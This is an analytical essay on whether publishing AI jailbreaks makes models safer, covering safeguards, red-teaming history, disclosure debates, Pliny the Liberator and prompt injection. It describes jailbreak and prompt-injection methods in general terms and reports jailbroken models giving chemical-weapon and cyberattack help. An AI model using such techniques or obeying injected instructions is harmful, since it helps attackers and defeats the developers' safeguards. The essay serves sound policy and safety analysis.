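# Does publishing AI jailbreaks make models safer, or only reveal what is already freely available?

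## What jailbreaking is and what the disagreement is about

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does something its safeguards should prevent. For example, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will help with chemistry homework but should decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. Safeguards include everything a developer uses to prevent misuse, from training the model to monitoring accounts. People have published jailbreaks since ChatGPT first appeared, usually on social media and without asking the developer. They say this makes the models safer, while others answer that the models only repeat information available in any library.

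### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text has no rule against any topic. Developers add refusals in a later round of training by showing the model which requests to answer and which to decline. The line is often hard to draw. People bring up violence with ChatGPT because they have read the news, are writing fiction or are frightened, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training the model to distinguish these conversations from those that move towards a threat. Such training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse the requests it should decline, but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

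Developers therefore put further systems around the model. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. To train its classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow, and generates artificial examples from it. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. In the company's tests, the first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

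Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and a developer can choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concerns a model that the company released in June 2026 and withdrew for more than two weeks after a jailbreak report led to US export controls. Anthropic had given the model a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This makes the model less useful to ordinary users. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI describes typing "What is protein?" and getting a weaker model instead of Fable 5.

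Monitoring works more slowly. Developers look through past conversations for patterns of misuse and close accounts. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. An account's record can also affect what the model will do. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Some developers limit access from the start. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

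A jailbreak affects each of these layers differently. To get around trained refusals, the user words a prohibited request so that the model responds as it would to an acceptable one. A classifier checks the exchange from outside the model, so it may still flag the request or the answer. Monitoring does not block the answer, but the user may later lose their account because of it.

Open-weight models are a special case because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer avoids the developer's classifiers and monitoring. The developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper on what AI testers can learn from computer security.

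Jailbreaks also vary in scope, from narrow ones that unblock one specific behaviour to universal ones that unblock a wide range of prohibited behaviours. Scope matters because serious harm usually takes several steps, and someone who has help with only one still has to manage the rest alone. Anthropic adds a minor category, in which the user gets something that was blocked as a safety margin but was unlikely to be dangerous. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

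### From the iPhone to ChatGPT

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, and before that from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes the iPhone's. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, explains that the Unix command chroot confines a user or program to one part of the drive, which programmers call a "jail". The first iPhone put music and contacts copied from a computer into such a jail, according to The Apple Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation*.

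Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 2007, and hackers reached its file system 12 days later. The Next Web traces the term "jailbreaking" to the phrase "escape from jail" in the hackers' chat channel. The meaning then widened, and Vice defines jailbreaking an iPhone as disabling the mechanism that stops it running code Apple has not approved.

Early iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software, as Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study of the first people to attack chatbots for fun. The parallel with AI is limited because jailbreaking a phone mostly affects the owner's own device, while a jailbroken chatbot may produce something the user can use against other people.

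When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Inie and colleagues write that each time a major company released another model, public accounts of its failures followed within hours. A few prolific users kept collections that became a public resource. Developers also consulted these collections, because they urgently needed people who could find weaknesses in their models. Users could jailbreak a chatbot in plain English, without the specialist knowledge that jailbreaking a phone had required.

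Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023, including professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewees had no settled name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. Many gave curiosity or play as a major motive, and some spoke of improving security or reducing harm. None admitted to an interest in crime, but the researchers concede that people were unlikely to do so in an interview. The researchers also recruited people who posted openly, so they learned little about those who kept their jailbreaks private.

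### What red-teaming meant before AI

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A public jailbreaker who calls his work red-teaming is therefore claiming to be on the defenders' side, and the history of the term is relevant to whether that claim fits.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their own defences in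 much the same way.

In computer security, a red team attacks a system with its owner's agreement. The US standards institute NIST defines a red team in its glossary as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Before the team starts, it agrees on rules of engagement with the owner, which set what it may attack and where it must stop. Sinha and colleagues note that these rules also cover legal protection and the timetable for publishing.

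The term "red-teaming" became looser when it was adopted in AI. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers", which allows for testing without a developer's involvement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders' tests of released systems, with or without explicit consent. Inie and colleagues treat the absence of malice as essential to red-teaming, whereas a jailbreak can serve good or bad ends. The companies' own exercises also follow no common standard. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, nearly all run by AI companies, and found that only three had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour.

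Most public jailbreakers have no authorisation, so they are not a red team in the established sense. In 2024 the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws, and Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Testers without permission are not necessarily hostile, but they have no agreement about what they may try or who should hear about the result first.

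### Disclosure, baseline and uplift

Five more terms come up throughout the dispute. Three concern what someone does with a flaw after finding it, and two concern how much the flaw helps an attacker.

- Public disclosure means publishing a flaw for everyone at once, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Example: a user posts a working jailbreak on Reddit an hour after finding it.
- Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing later, if at all. Example: researchers who could extract training data from an OpenAI model told the company, which patched the flaw, although Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same one.
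- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms. Example: a company offers a fixed sum for the first universal jailbreak of a new model, on condition that the finder keeps it confidential.
- The baseline is the set of tools and information a person would have without the jailbreak. Example: a student with a question about toxic chemicals already has a search engine, a university library and several other chatbots.
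- Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the baseline alone. Example: a model that finds a software flaw no other tool can find gives an attacker uplift, and one that repeats an encyclopaedia entry gives none.

Whether an output can be dismissed as "already available" depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when (the company assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would give an attacker nothing today. Availability also depends on the reader, since information a chemist already knows may be new to a teenager.

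### Two claims about different things

An explainer from the technology news site Decrypt presents the two claims as the public usually hears them. Jailbreakers, including the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, say they find harmful flaws so that developers can fix them. The common reply is that whatever a jailbreak produces is already in old manuals, textbooks and search results. Researchers make a similar argument. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that researchers who study jailbreaks often don't check whether a web search would have turned up the same content.

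These claims answer different questions. The jailbreakers' claim is about what finding flaws achieves, while the textbook claim is about how much harm the outputs can do. Both could be true, because a jailbreak that yields only textbook material may still show the developer a flaw that would let a more capable model produce something worse. Both could also be false, if the outputs were dangerous and nobody repaired the flaws.

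The claim that publishing jailbreaks makes models safer is in some tension with the claim that it only reveals what is already freely available. If the outputs are harmless, publishing a jailbreak does little damage, but fixing it also prevents little damage. A jailbreaker who defends his work by saying the same information is in the library therefore gives up part of his reason for doing it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks has separate scores for uplift, which it calls "capability gain", and for how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. If the uplift score is zero, the rating stops there and the finding counts as merely informational. On the second score, a jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publication therefore makes a jailbreak more serious on this scale, but only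 if the jailbreak provides uplift. Anthropic sells the models in question and has an interest in hearing about flaws before the public does, but the reasoning still points to a third position, that people should look for jailbreaks and report them privately.

Which position is right depends on four questions of fact.

- Do the outputs add to the baseline? If a search engine does as well, the danger of publishing is small, and so is the benefit of a repair. The answer may differ between subjects and between models.
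- Are the outputs any good? A model that has stopped refusing can still be wrong, and a novice may not notice. Researchers call the loss of accuracy in answers obtained through a jailbreak the jailbreak tax.
- Do published jailbreaks get fixed? Programmers can often close an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. The case for publishing is much weaker if developers can block the exact wording that someone posted and little else.
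- Who uses them? A published jailbreak reaches developers and the merely curious along with anyone who means harm. OpenAI's account of the malicious users it caught, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported it, was that most were using AI to speed up old methods and had gained no new offensive capability. That account covers only the users OpenAI caught.

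## The case that public jailbreaking makes models safer

People who publish jailbreaks rarely set out their argument in full. Their interviews, read alongside older essays on software security, contain four premises:

1. Companies release models with flaws that their own staff missed.
2. Outsiders find flaws that insiders do not.
3. Disclosing a flaw gets it fixed.
4. The gain in safety is greater than the help that disclosure gives to attackers.

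The argument needs all four. If outsiders find real flaws that nobody then repairs, for example, publishing them may only help attackers.

### Pliny the Liberator and BT6

The best-known person to make this argument is Pliny the Liberator, who went by Pliny the Prompter in 2024. On 13 May that year, he posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o on X about four hours after OpenAI presented the model. VentureBeat (2024) then interviewed him by direct message.

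When the interviewer asked what he would say to people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, Pliny replied that responsible red-teaming offers "the best chance we have" of finding dangerous flaws and patching them in time. He thought most AI companies understood that publishing jailbreak techniques was "a public service", because "in a way we're helping do their job for them". Companies had sent him warnings, but none had banned him.

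His other reasons had less to do with repairs. He hated being told he couldn't do something and saw each jailbreak as "a personal victory" over a company's researchers and resources. He also thought jailbroken models were more useful, such as for jokes and medical or financial analysis, and that companies would probably do better to remove their models' "chains". Because he wanted fewer restrictions, he had little reason to care whether companies repaired them.

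By December 2025 Pliny was leading BT6, a group of hackers, which he and fellow member John V discussed in *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview. The show notes describe BT6 as a "white-hat" collective of 28 operators, meaning that its members attack systems without criminal intent. John V gave its principles as "radical transparency and radical open source". The group asks clients to let it publish the data from its tests, and some clients withdraw as a result. John V conceded that the group was open source only "up until we can't be".

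Pliny argued for openness mostly on the grounds that the AI companies "don't have enough researchers to explore the entire latent space on their own", by which he meant roughly everything a model could produce. Outsiders do much of this exploring, so he thought they should see the results, if necessary after a delay. He declined to take part in an Anthropic bug bounty because the company would not publish the jailbreak attempts it was collecting.

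Pliny was much less interested in making models refuse. He called it "a waste of time" to connect guardrails with safety, and said BT6 avoided contracts for that kind of work. The group prefers to look for weaknesses in the software around a model, such as a gap that could let an AI assistant leak someone's credit card number, and it advises clients to fix that software before they try to retrain the model. He therefore defends public jailbreaking as a way to explore models and protect the systems around them, rather than as a way to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon.

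### Whether outsiders find what developers miss

Few people dispute that companies release models with flaws. According to the podcast network TWiT, Pliny has said that no company has built a model he couldn't crack. He has a reputation to maintain, but researchers who report jailbreaks privately describe much the same thing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. The techniques were simple and already public, so the companies could have tried them too.

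It is harder to show that outsiders find things that a company's own testers would not. An interview study by Inie and colleagues gives some evidence from the first months of ChatGPT. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video interviews, in which they also invited people to demonstrate an attack. They analysed the interviews using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the material instead of testing one chosen beforehand. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages and sorted the labels into 16 categories. One interviewee joined them as an analyst partway through.

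Besides curiosity and fun, many interviewees were motivated by worry about what would happen if nobody attacked the models openly, and some wanted an audience or a job. The most useful testimony for the jailbreakers' case came from a member of a company's professional red team. The team had begun with a framework from academic research, but for chatbots it started again and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months". Professional red teams for chatbots barely existed at the time, so this shows that outsiders had a head start in early 2023 but is weaker evidence about today.

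Outsiders have also found new types of attack. In July 2023 university researchers published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, which the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*. They developed their attacks on open-weight models and then tried them on commercial ones, succeeding 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The companies learned that a flaw in someone else's model could also exist in theirs.

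A company's testers may miss problems because of what the company asks them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length and how precisely they named a harm. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to attack five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

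Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not, although other differences between the five originals may explain part of that gap. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. The attackers in the experiment were all AI models, so human testers may respond differently to the same instructions. Another AI model judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

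If the finding does hold for people, it favours outside testers, because the company hasn't told them where to look. They add to the company's own coverage, but they also have habits that leave gaps. Interviewees in the study of early jailbreakers described games such as getting a chatbot to give a methamphetamine recipe or explain how to raise the dead. In their 2024 case studies, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds of testers with limited time kept returning to areas where attacks were easy, so harder areas could go completely untested.

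### The analogy with software security

The claim that disclosure gets flaws fixed comes from ordinary software, and Schneier made the classic case for it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* in 2007. He argued that a flaw in a program mostly hurts its users, so the company selling it has little reason to spend money on a repair. Publishing the flaw gives the company a reason to fix it, because bad publicity hurts the company.

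Schneier supports this with the history of software flaws. Researchers at first reported the details privately to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers then announced that a flaw existed without giving details, the companies called it "theoretical". Companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details. Private reporting with a deadline later became normal, but Schneier thinks it works only while the researcher can still threaten to publish.

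Some in the industry disagreed. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said users would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*). Another critic, Marcus Ranum, regarded disclosure as a marketing ploy that had created a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to a post to the Bugtraq mailing list (smcalearney, 2007, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*).

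The economic part of the analogy applies well to AI. When someone uses a jailbroken model to hurt people, most of the victims are neither the company nor its customers. AI companies have also ignored private reports, much as software companies once did. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, about a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a researcher who privately reported a series of flaws in AI tools and found that "in an alarming number of cases" the company did nothing.

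The technical part of the analogy is weaker, because a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. It exploits tendencies the model learned in training, and the same request can take countless forms. *The AI Security Challenge That Will Define 2026* (2025), from the newsletter Learn Prompting, says that "you can patch a bug, you can't patch a brain". Schneier wrote in 2023 that OpenAI could block the specific example the researchers had published, but that "there are infinitely more where that came from". He doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against such attacks.

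Pliny's own experience also weakens his argument. In the VentureBeat interview where he spoke of "patching" vulnerabilities, he said that "none of my jailbreaks have ever been fully patched". When people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could usually revive it with minor changes. He hoped his work would show companies that guardrails and content filters were "relatively fruitless endeavors". If he was right, companies cannot do the patching that he gave as his reason for publishing. VentureBeat did report that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak. Both statements can be true if OpenAI blocked the wording he had posted without fixing the underlying weakness.

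There is also evidence that published jailbreaks improve defences to some degree. Pliny told Latent Space that Anthropic had trained heavily against one of his older jailbreaks, which he then had to modify. John V added that several AI security start-ups copy material from BASI, the group's online community of about 40,000 people, to build their own guardrails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic than Pliny and think companies "can usually implement a fix" once they know of a jailbreak. They point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Such a partial repair slows the next attacker down somewhat, even if it would not count as a patch in ordinary software.

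Software has since become a weaker precedent. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, agrees with Microsoft that users now have to install patches "immediately", because AI can work out an attack by studying the patch. Full disclosure was easier to defend when users had days or weeks to update.

### Exposing a false assurance of safety

A defender of public jailbreaking can argue that publication is worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to a repair, because people should know that the safeguards fail. Some of the early jailbreakers gave this as their reason. One told Inie and colleagues that he didn't want OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or anyone else to believe that the company had its models under control. He wanted people to see that a clever opponent could make the models "break down immediately". Schneier (2008) made a similar point about software in *Boston Court's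 Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, writing that when the law forces researchers into secrecy, companies make inflated claims and customers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) contains the fullest version of the argument. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. The author thinks nobody can fix this completely. When a company blocks one prompt and calls the problem solved, it creates "an illusion of security that leaves users exposed", since another prompt often turns up the same day. The post compares prompt injections to malware. Security teams share the fingerprints of new malware as soon as they can, and nobody claims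 to have fixed malware by adding one fingerprint to a blocklist.

Some people in the field argue that disclosing successful attacks "does nothing to make anyone safer" because no patch exists. Miessler, who quotes this argument in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, answers that defenders still benefit from knowing how real attacks work, and that an imperfect control is better than none.

The safety benefit of publishing depends largely on who can act on the information. A person who learns about prompt injection can protect themselves by not giving an AI assistant access to their email. One early jailbreaker made this point to developers and told Inie and colleagues that "there are some applications that you shouldn't build" until someone finds a fix. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the likely victim is a stranger who can't protect themselves this way. Publishing the jailbreak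 protects that stranger only if a company, a customer or a government responds, for example by delaying a model or limiting who can use it.

Supporters of public red-teaming have proposed a safer way to produce the same evidence. Companies would allow jailbreaking that their terms now prohibit, and each would name a harmless output that its model must never produce, such as a story about Victorian England. Anyone who obtained that output could show, without publishing anything dangerous, that the company could not control its model. They could also keep the technique secret, so that the company couldn't just block it and declare the problem solved. The test would be valid only if the company guarded the harmless output exactly as well as it guards the dangerous ones.

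A public jailbreak can at least disprove a safety claim, which official red-teaming often cannot do. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that AI red-teaming was too loosely defined to assure anyone that a model was safe. The US government's definition left open which risks testers should look for, who should take part and what should happen to the results. They wrote that companies and officials who offered red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little. The criticism also applies to jailbreakers who say a model is safe because they failed to break it. The criticism matters less when they succeed, since one working jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that none exists. But a screenshot of a jailbreak doesn't show how often it works or how much harm the answer could do.

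### What another jailbreak adds

People who accept that the early jailbreaks were valuable may still doubt the value of publishing more. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, makes this objection in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a leading machine-learning conference. He compares jailbreak research to the contests over ImageNet, a collection of pictures on which researchers competed for years to gain another point of accuracy. He says most new papers exploit a well-known weakness slightly more often. For instance, researchers already know that role-play can get around a model's safeguards, so they learn nothing important from another fictional scenario.

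Rando would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence its makers claim is robust, or that finds a weakness in a new kind of system. He sees little value in showing that a small change defeats a patch, because patches are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place. His standard would rule out much of what people share on social media, although his post is about academic papers.

He records three replies from colleagues:

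- Researchers are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers should help decide what is worth doing. Rando agrees, but thinks posts like his encourage people to reflect before they start.
- Minor papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this and would still send newcomers to more promising problems where possible.
- Systems are becoming harder to break, so the field may be making progress. Rando grants that they are more robust in practice. He puts most of this down to companies surrounding their models with more components and keeping the details secret, which also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has solved the basic problem.

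The reply about newcomers is the most relevant to public jailbreaking. BASI has taught many people to jailbreak, and some of them now do security work. But a community can train its members on old jailbreaks, or share new ones among a few people, without immediately publishing each discovery.

### Weighing the gain against the help given to attackers

Schneier acknowledged in 2007 that full disclosure informs criminals at the same time as everyone else. He thought the benefits were usually much greater, partly because capable attackers find flaws without help. Pliny similarly told Latent Space that any seasoned attacker who meets a guardrail will quickly switch to another model. This makes publication look less dangerous, but it also makes repairs look less useful, because fixing one company's model doesn't stop attackers who can use another.

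Both men had skilled attackers in mind, but a published jailbreak is more useful to unskilled ones. As VentureBeat noted, anyone could paste Pliny's GPT-4o prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Such a group would save time if someone else published a working prompt.

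None of these writers has measured the benefits and harms of publishing jailbreaks, and the balance between them has probably changed since 2024. VentureBeat's examples of what the GPT-4o jailbreak made possible were explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose X-rays. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They favour outside testing but think it is unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the company has fixed it. In July 2026, Pliny himself decided to withhold one.

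## The case that jailbreak outputs are already freely available

Pliny's decision to withhold a jailbreak makes the most sense if someone could do real harm with the answers it unlocks. Many people doubt this. They argue that language models learn mainly from public text, so anyone who wants the information can get it without the model, and a jailbreak adds little harm.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly used this argument at a US Senate forum on 13 September 2023. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 had given his engineers a detailed guide to making anthrax. According to two senators who were there, Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that no such guides came up there, and that Llama 2 gave more detail than any video would. The participants moved on without settling who was right.

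In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the AI security company Blue41, Van hamme writes that a successful jailbreak provides little that people can't already get from search engines, textbooks or online communities. He adds that serious attackers have the easier option of downloading a capable open-weight model with its safeguards already removed.

### Two conclusions from the same argument

Some people, including Pliny, conclude that the drawbacks of safeguards outweigh their benefits. The hosts of Latent Space summed up his view of guardrails as "security theater that punishes capability while doing nothing for real safety". One reason for this view is that open-weight models are close behind commercial ones.

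Others conclude only that a particular jailbreak is not an emergency. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defended the model partly by arguing that other public models could do what the reported jailbreak had unlocked, although the think tank CNAS (2026) described the jailbreak's severity as contested. The same statement defended Anthropic's own safeguards as unusually strong, so it was not an argument against safeguards. Van hamme also thinks jailbreaks do modest harm now, but he expects this to change as people give models control over software, payments and email, so he wants research on safeguards to continue.

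It takes much more evidence to show that safeguards are pointless than to show that one jailbreak is no emergency. Beyond the outputs of that one jailbreak, a person has to show that everything the safeguards block is available elsewhere, including whatever the next model will be able to do.

### Bomb manuals before AI

People argued about bomb manuals in much the same way long before chatbots. The best-known manual, *The Anarchist Cookbook*, came out in 1971. Congress took up the subject after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the bombing, someone had posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it illegal to distribute such instructions while intending or knowing that someone would use them to commit a crime. Congress left her proposal out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law and asked the attorney general for a study instead.

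The Department of Justice (1997) began by checking how easily people could get bomb-making instructions. A "cursory search" of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications, and the FBI's explosives unit had about 48 underground titles in its own library. Books for road builders and farmers were just as useful, including a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from land. One website offered more than 110 texts. The officials concluded that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions.

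The department thought bomb-making literature "may play a significant role" in helping criminals. Investigators had found a copy of the *Cookbook* at the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted that he had copied a device from a *Reader's Digest* article about those murders. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had taken from the internet.

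This evidence shows that criminals use public instructions, but it doesn't show how many bombings any one manual caused. A bomber who had never seen the *Cookbook* could have used one of the other books. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI had not tried to relate the increase to the spread of instructions. The department admitted it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, the instructions explained.

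The study helped Feinstein's supporters, but it took them two more years to pass a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts how House and Senate negotiators removed the proposal from defence bills in 1996 and 1997. The proposal passed in 1999 as part of a bill about the affairs of a single company, Kerr-McGee. The law makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends someone to use them for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

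Congress thus left most publication legal, and Feinstein herself did not want to ban what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* printed about explosives. Someone who posts a recipe publicly does not commit this offence if they neither intend a crime nor know of a reader who plans one. Matsakis (2023) wrote in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that the law "seemingly wasn't very effective".

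### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, had shot himself just before the blast. Police announced six days later that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. Fortune (2025) reported that he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Police slides, described in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, showed that he also asked where he could legally buy guns, explosive material and fireworks along his route.

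The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which someone had used ChatGPT to help "build a particular device", according to MPR News (2025). OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements can be true, since public information can help someone build a device. Neither establishes whether Livelsberger would have built the device without ChatGPT.

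There is no evidence that he used a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported that he sent at least 17 questions within an hour. Police had not released all of them, but those they displayed were in plain English, without the wording people typically use to get around safeguards. The case is therefore evidence about what an ordinary chatbot adds to public information, but it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing jailbreaks.

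### Four meanings of "available"

McMahill and OpenAI could both be right, partly because "available" can mean at least four things. Suppose someone with no mechanical training inherits a 1950s tractor that won't run properly.

- Published somewhere: the manufacturer printed a workshop manual in 1954, and a museum still has a copy. The owner may never learn that it exists.
- Findable by a layperson: a collector has put a scan of the manual online. The manufacturer made several versions of the engine, however, so the owner has to know which one to search for.
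- Understandable by a layperson: the manual tells the reader to adjust the valve clearances but assumes that a mechanic is reading and doesn't explain how. A tutor could explain it in a few minutes.
- Assembled and corrected for the case in hand: a previous owner fitted a carburettor from another tractor, so some of the manual's settings are wrong. A tutor who hears that the engine starts cold and dies after ten minutes can pick out the relevant pages, adjust the settings and notice if the owner has connected a hose to the wrong place.

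With enough time and patience, the owner might repair the tractor from manuals alone. Many people would give up, and a tutor would help most of them.

The Department of Justice showed that bomb-making instructions had been published and could be found. It had less evidence that novices could follow them. In one internet discussion the department quoted, a man complained that he had followed a posted recipe and "nearly blew my arms off". The person who replied mocked him without explaining what he had done wrong.

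In the Las Vegas case, OpenAI replied that the information ChatGPT gave was already public. Each fireworks shop presumably had an address that anyone could look up, but probably no web page listed the shops along Livelsberger's route. ChatGPT could save him the work of compiling that list, although he could have done it more slowly with a map and a search engine.

People who say that jailbroken answers are "in any library" have usually shown only that someone published the information. They also need to show that a person who wants the information can get it and use it without the model. Their critics can overestimate how much the model helps if they assume that a fluent answer to a specific question is correct.

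### Marginal risk

To measure what a model adds, researchers have to compare it with the alternatives. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing open-weight models by their marginal risk, the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. The same method suits jailbreaks, which also let people use a model without some of its safeguards. Marginal risk takes account of how well society can defend itself as well as what one person gains, which is called uplift.

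The framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

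Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six studies could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though the missing steps did not make them wrong.

They then applied the framework to two threats, with opposite results. They rated the marginal risk of one, the use of AI to find flaws in software, as low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model.

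The other threat was fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop and older face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But image models made it much easier for people without technical skill to target a specific person, and there had already been victims. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so nobody could recall them. The researchers rated the marginal risk as considerable and thought defence would be hard.

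The rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts". A jailbreak that unlocked this ability could add far more than a jailbreak of a 2024 model did.

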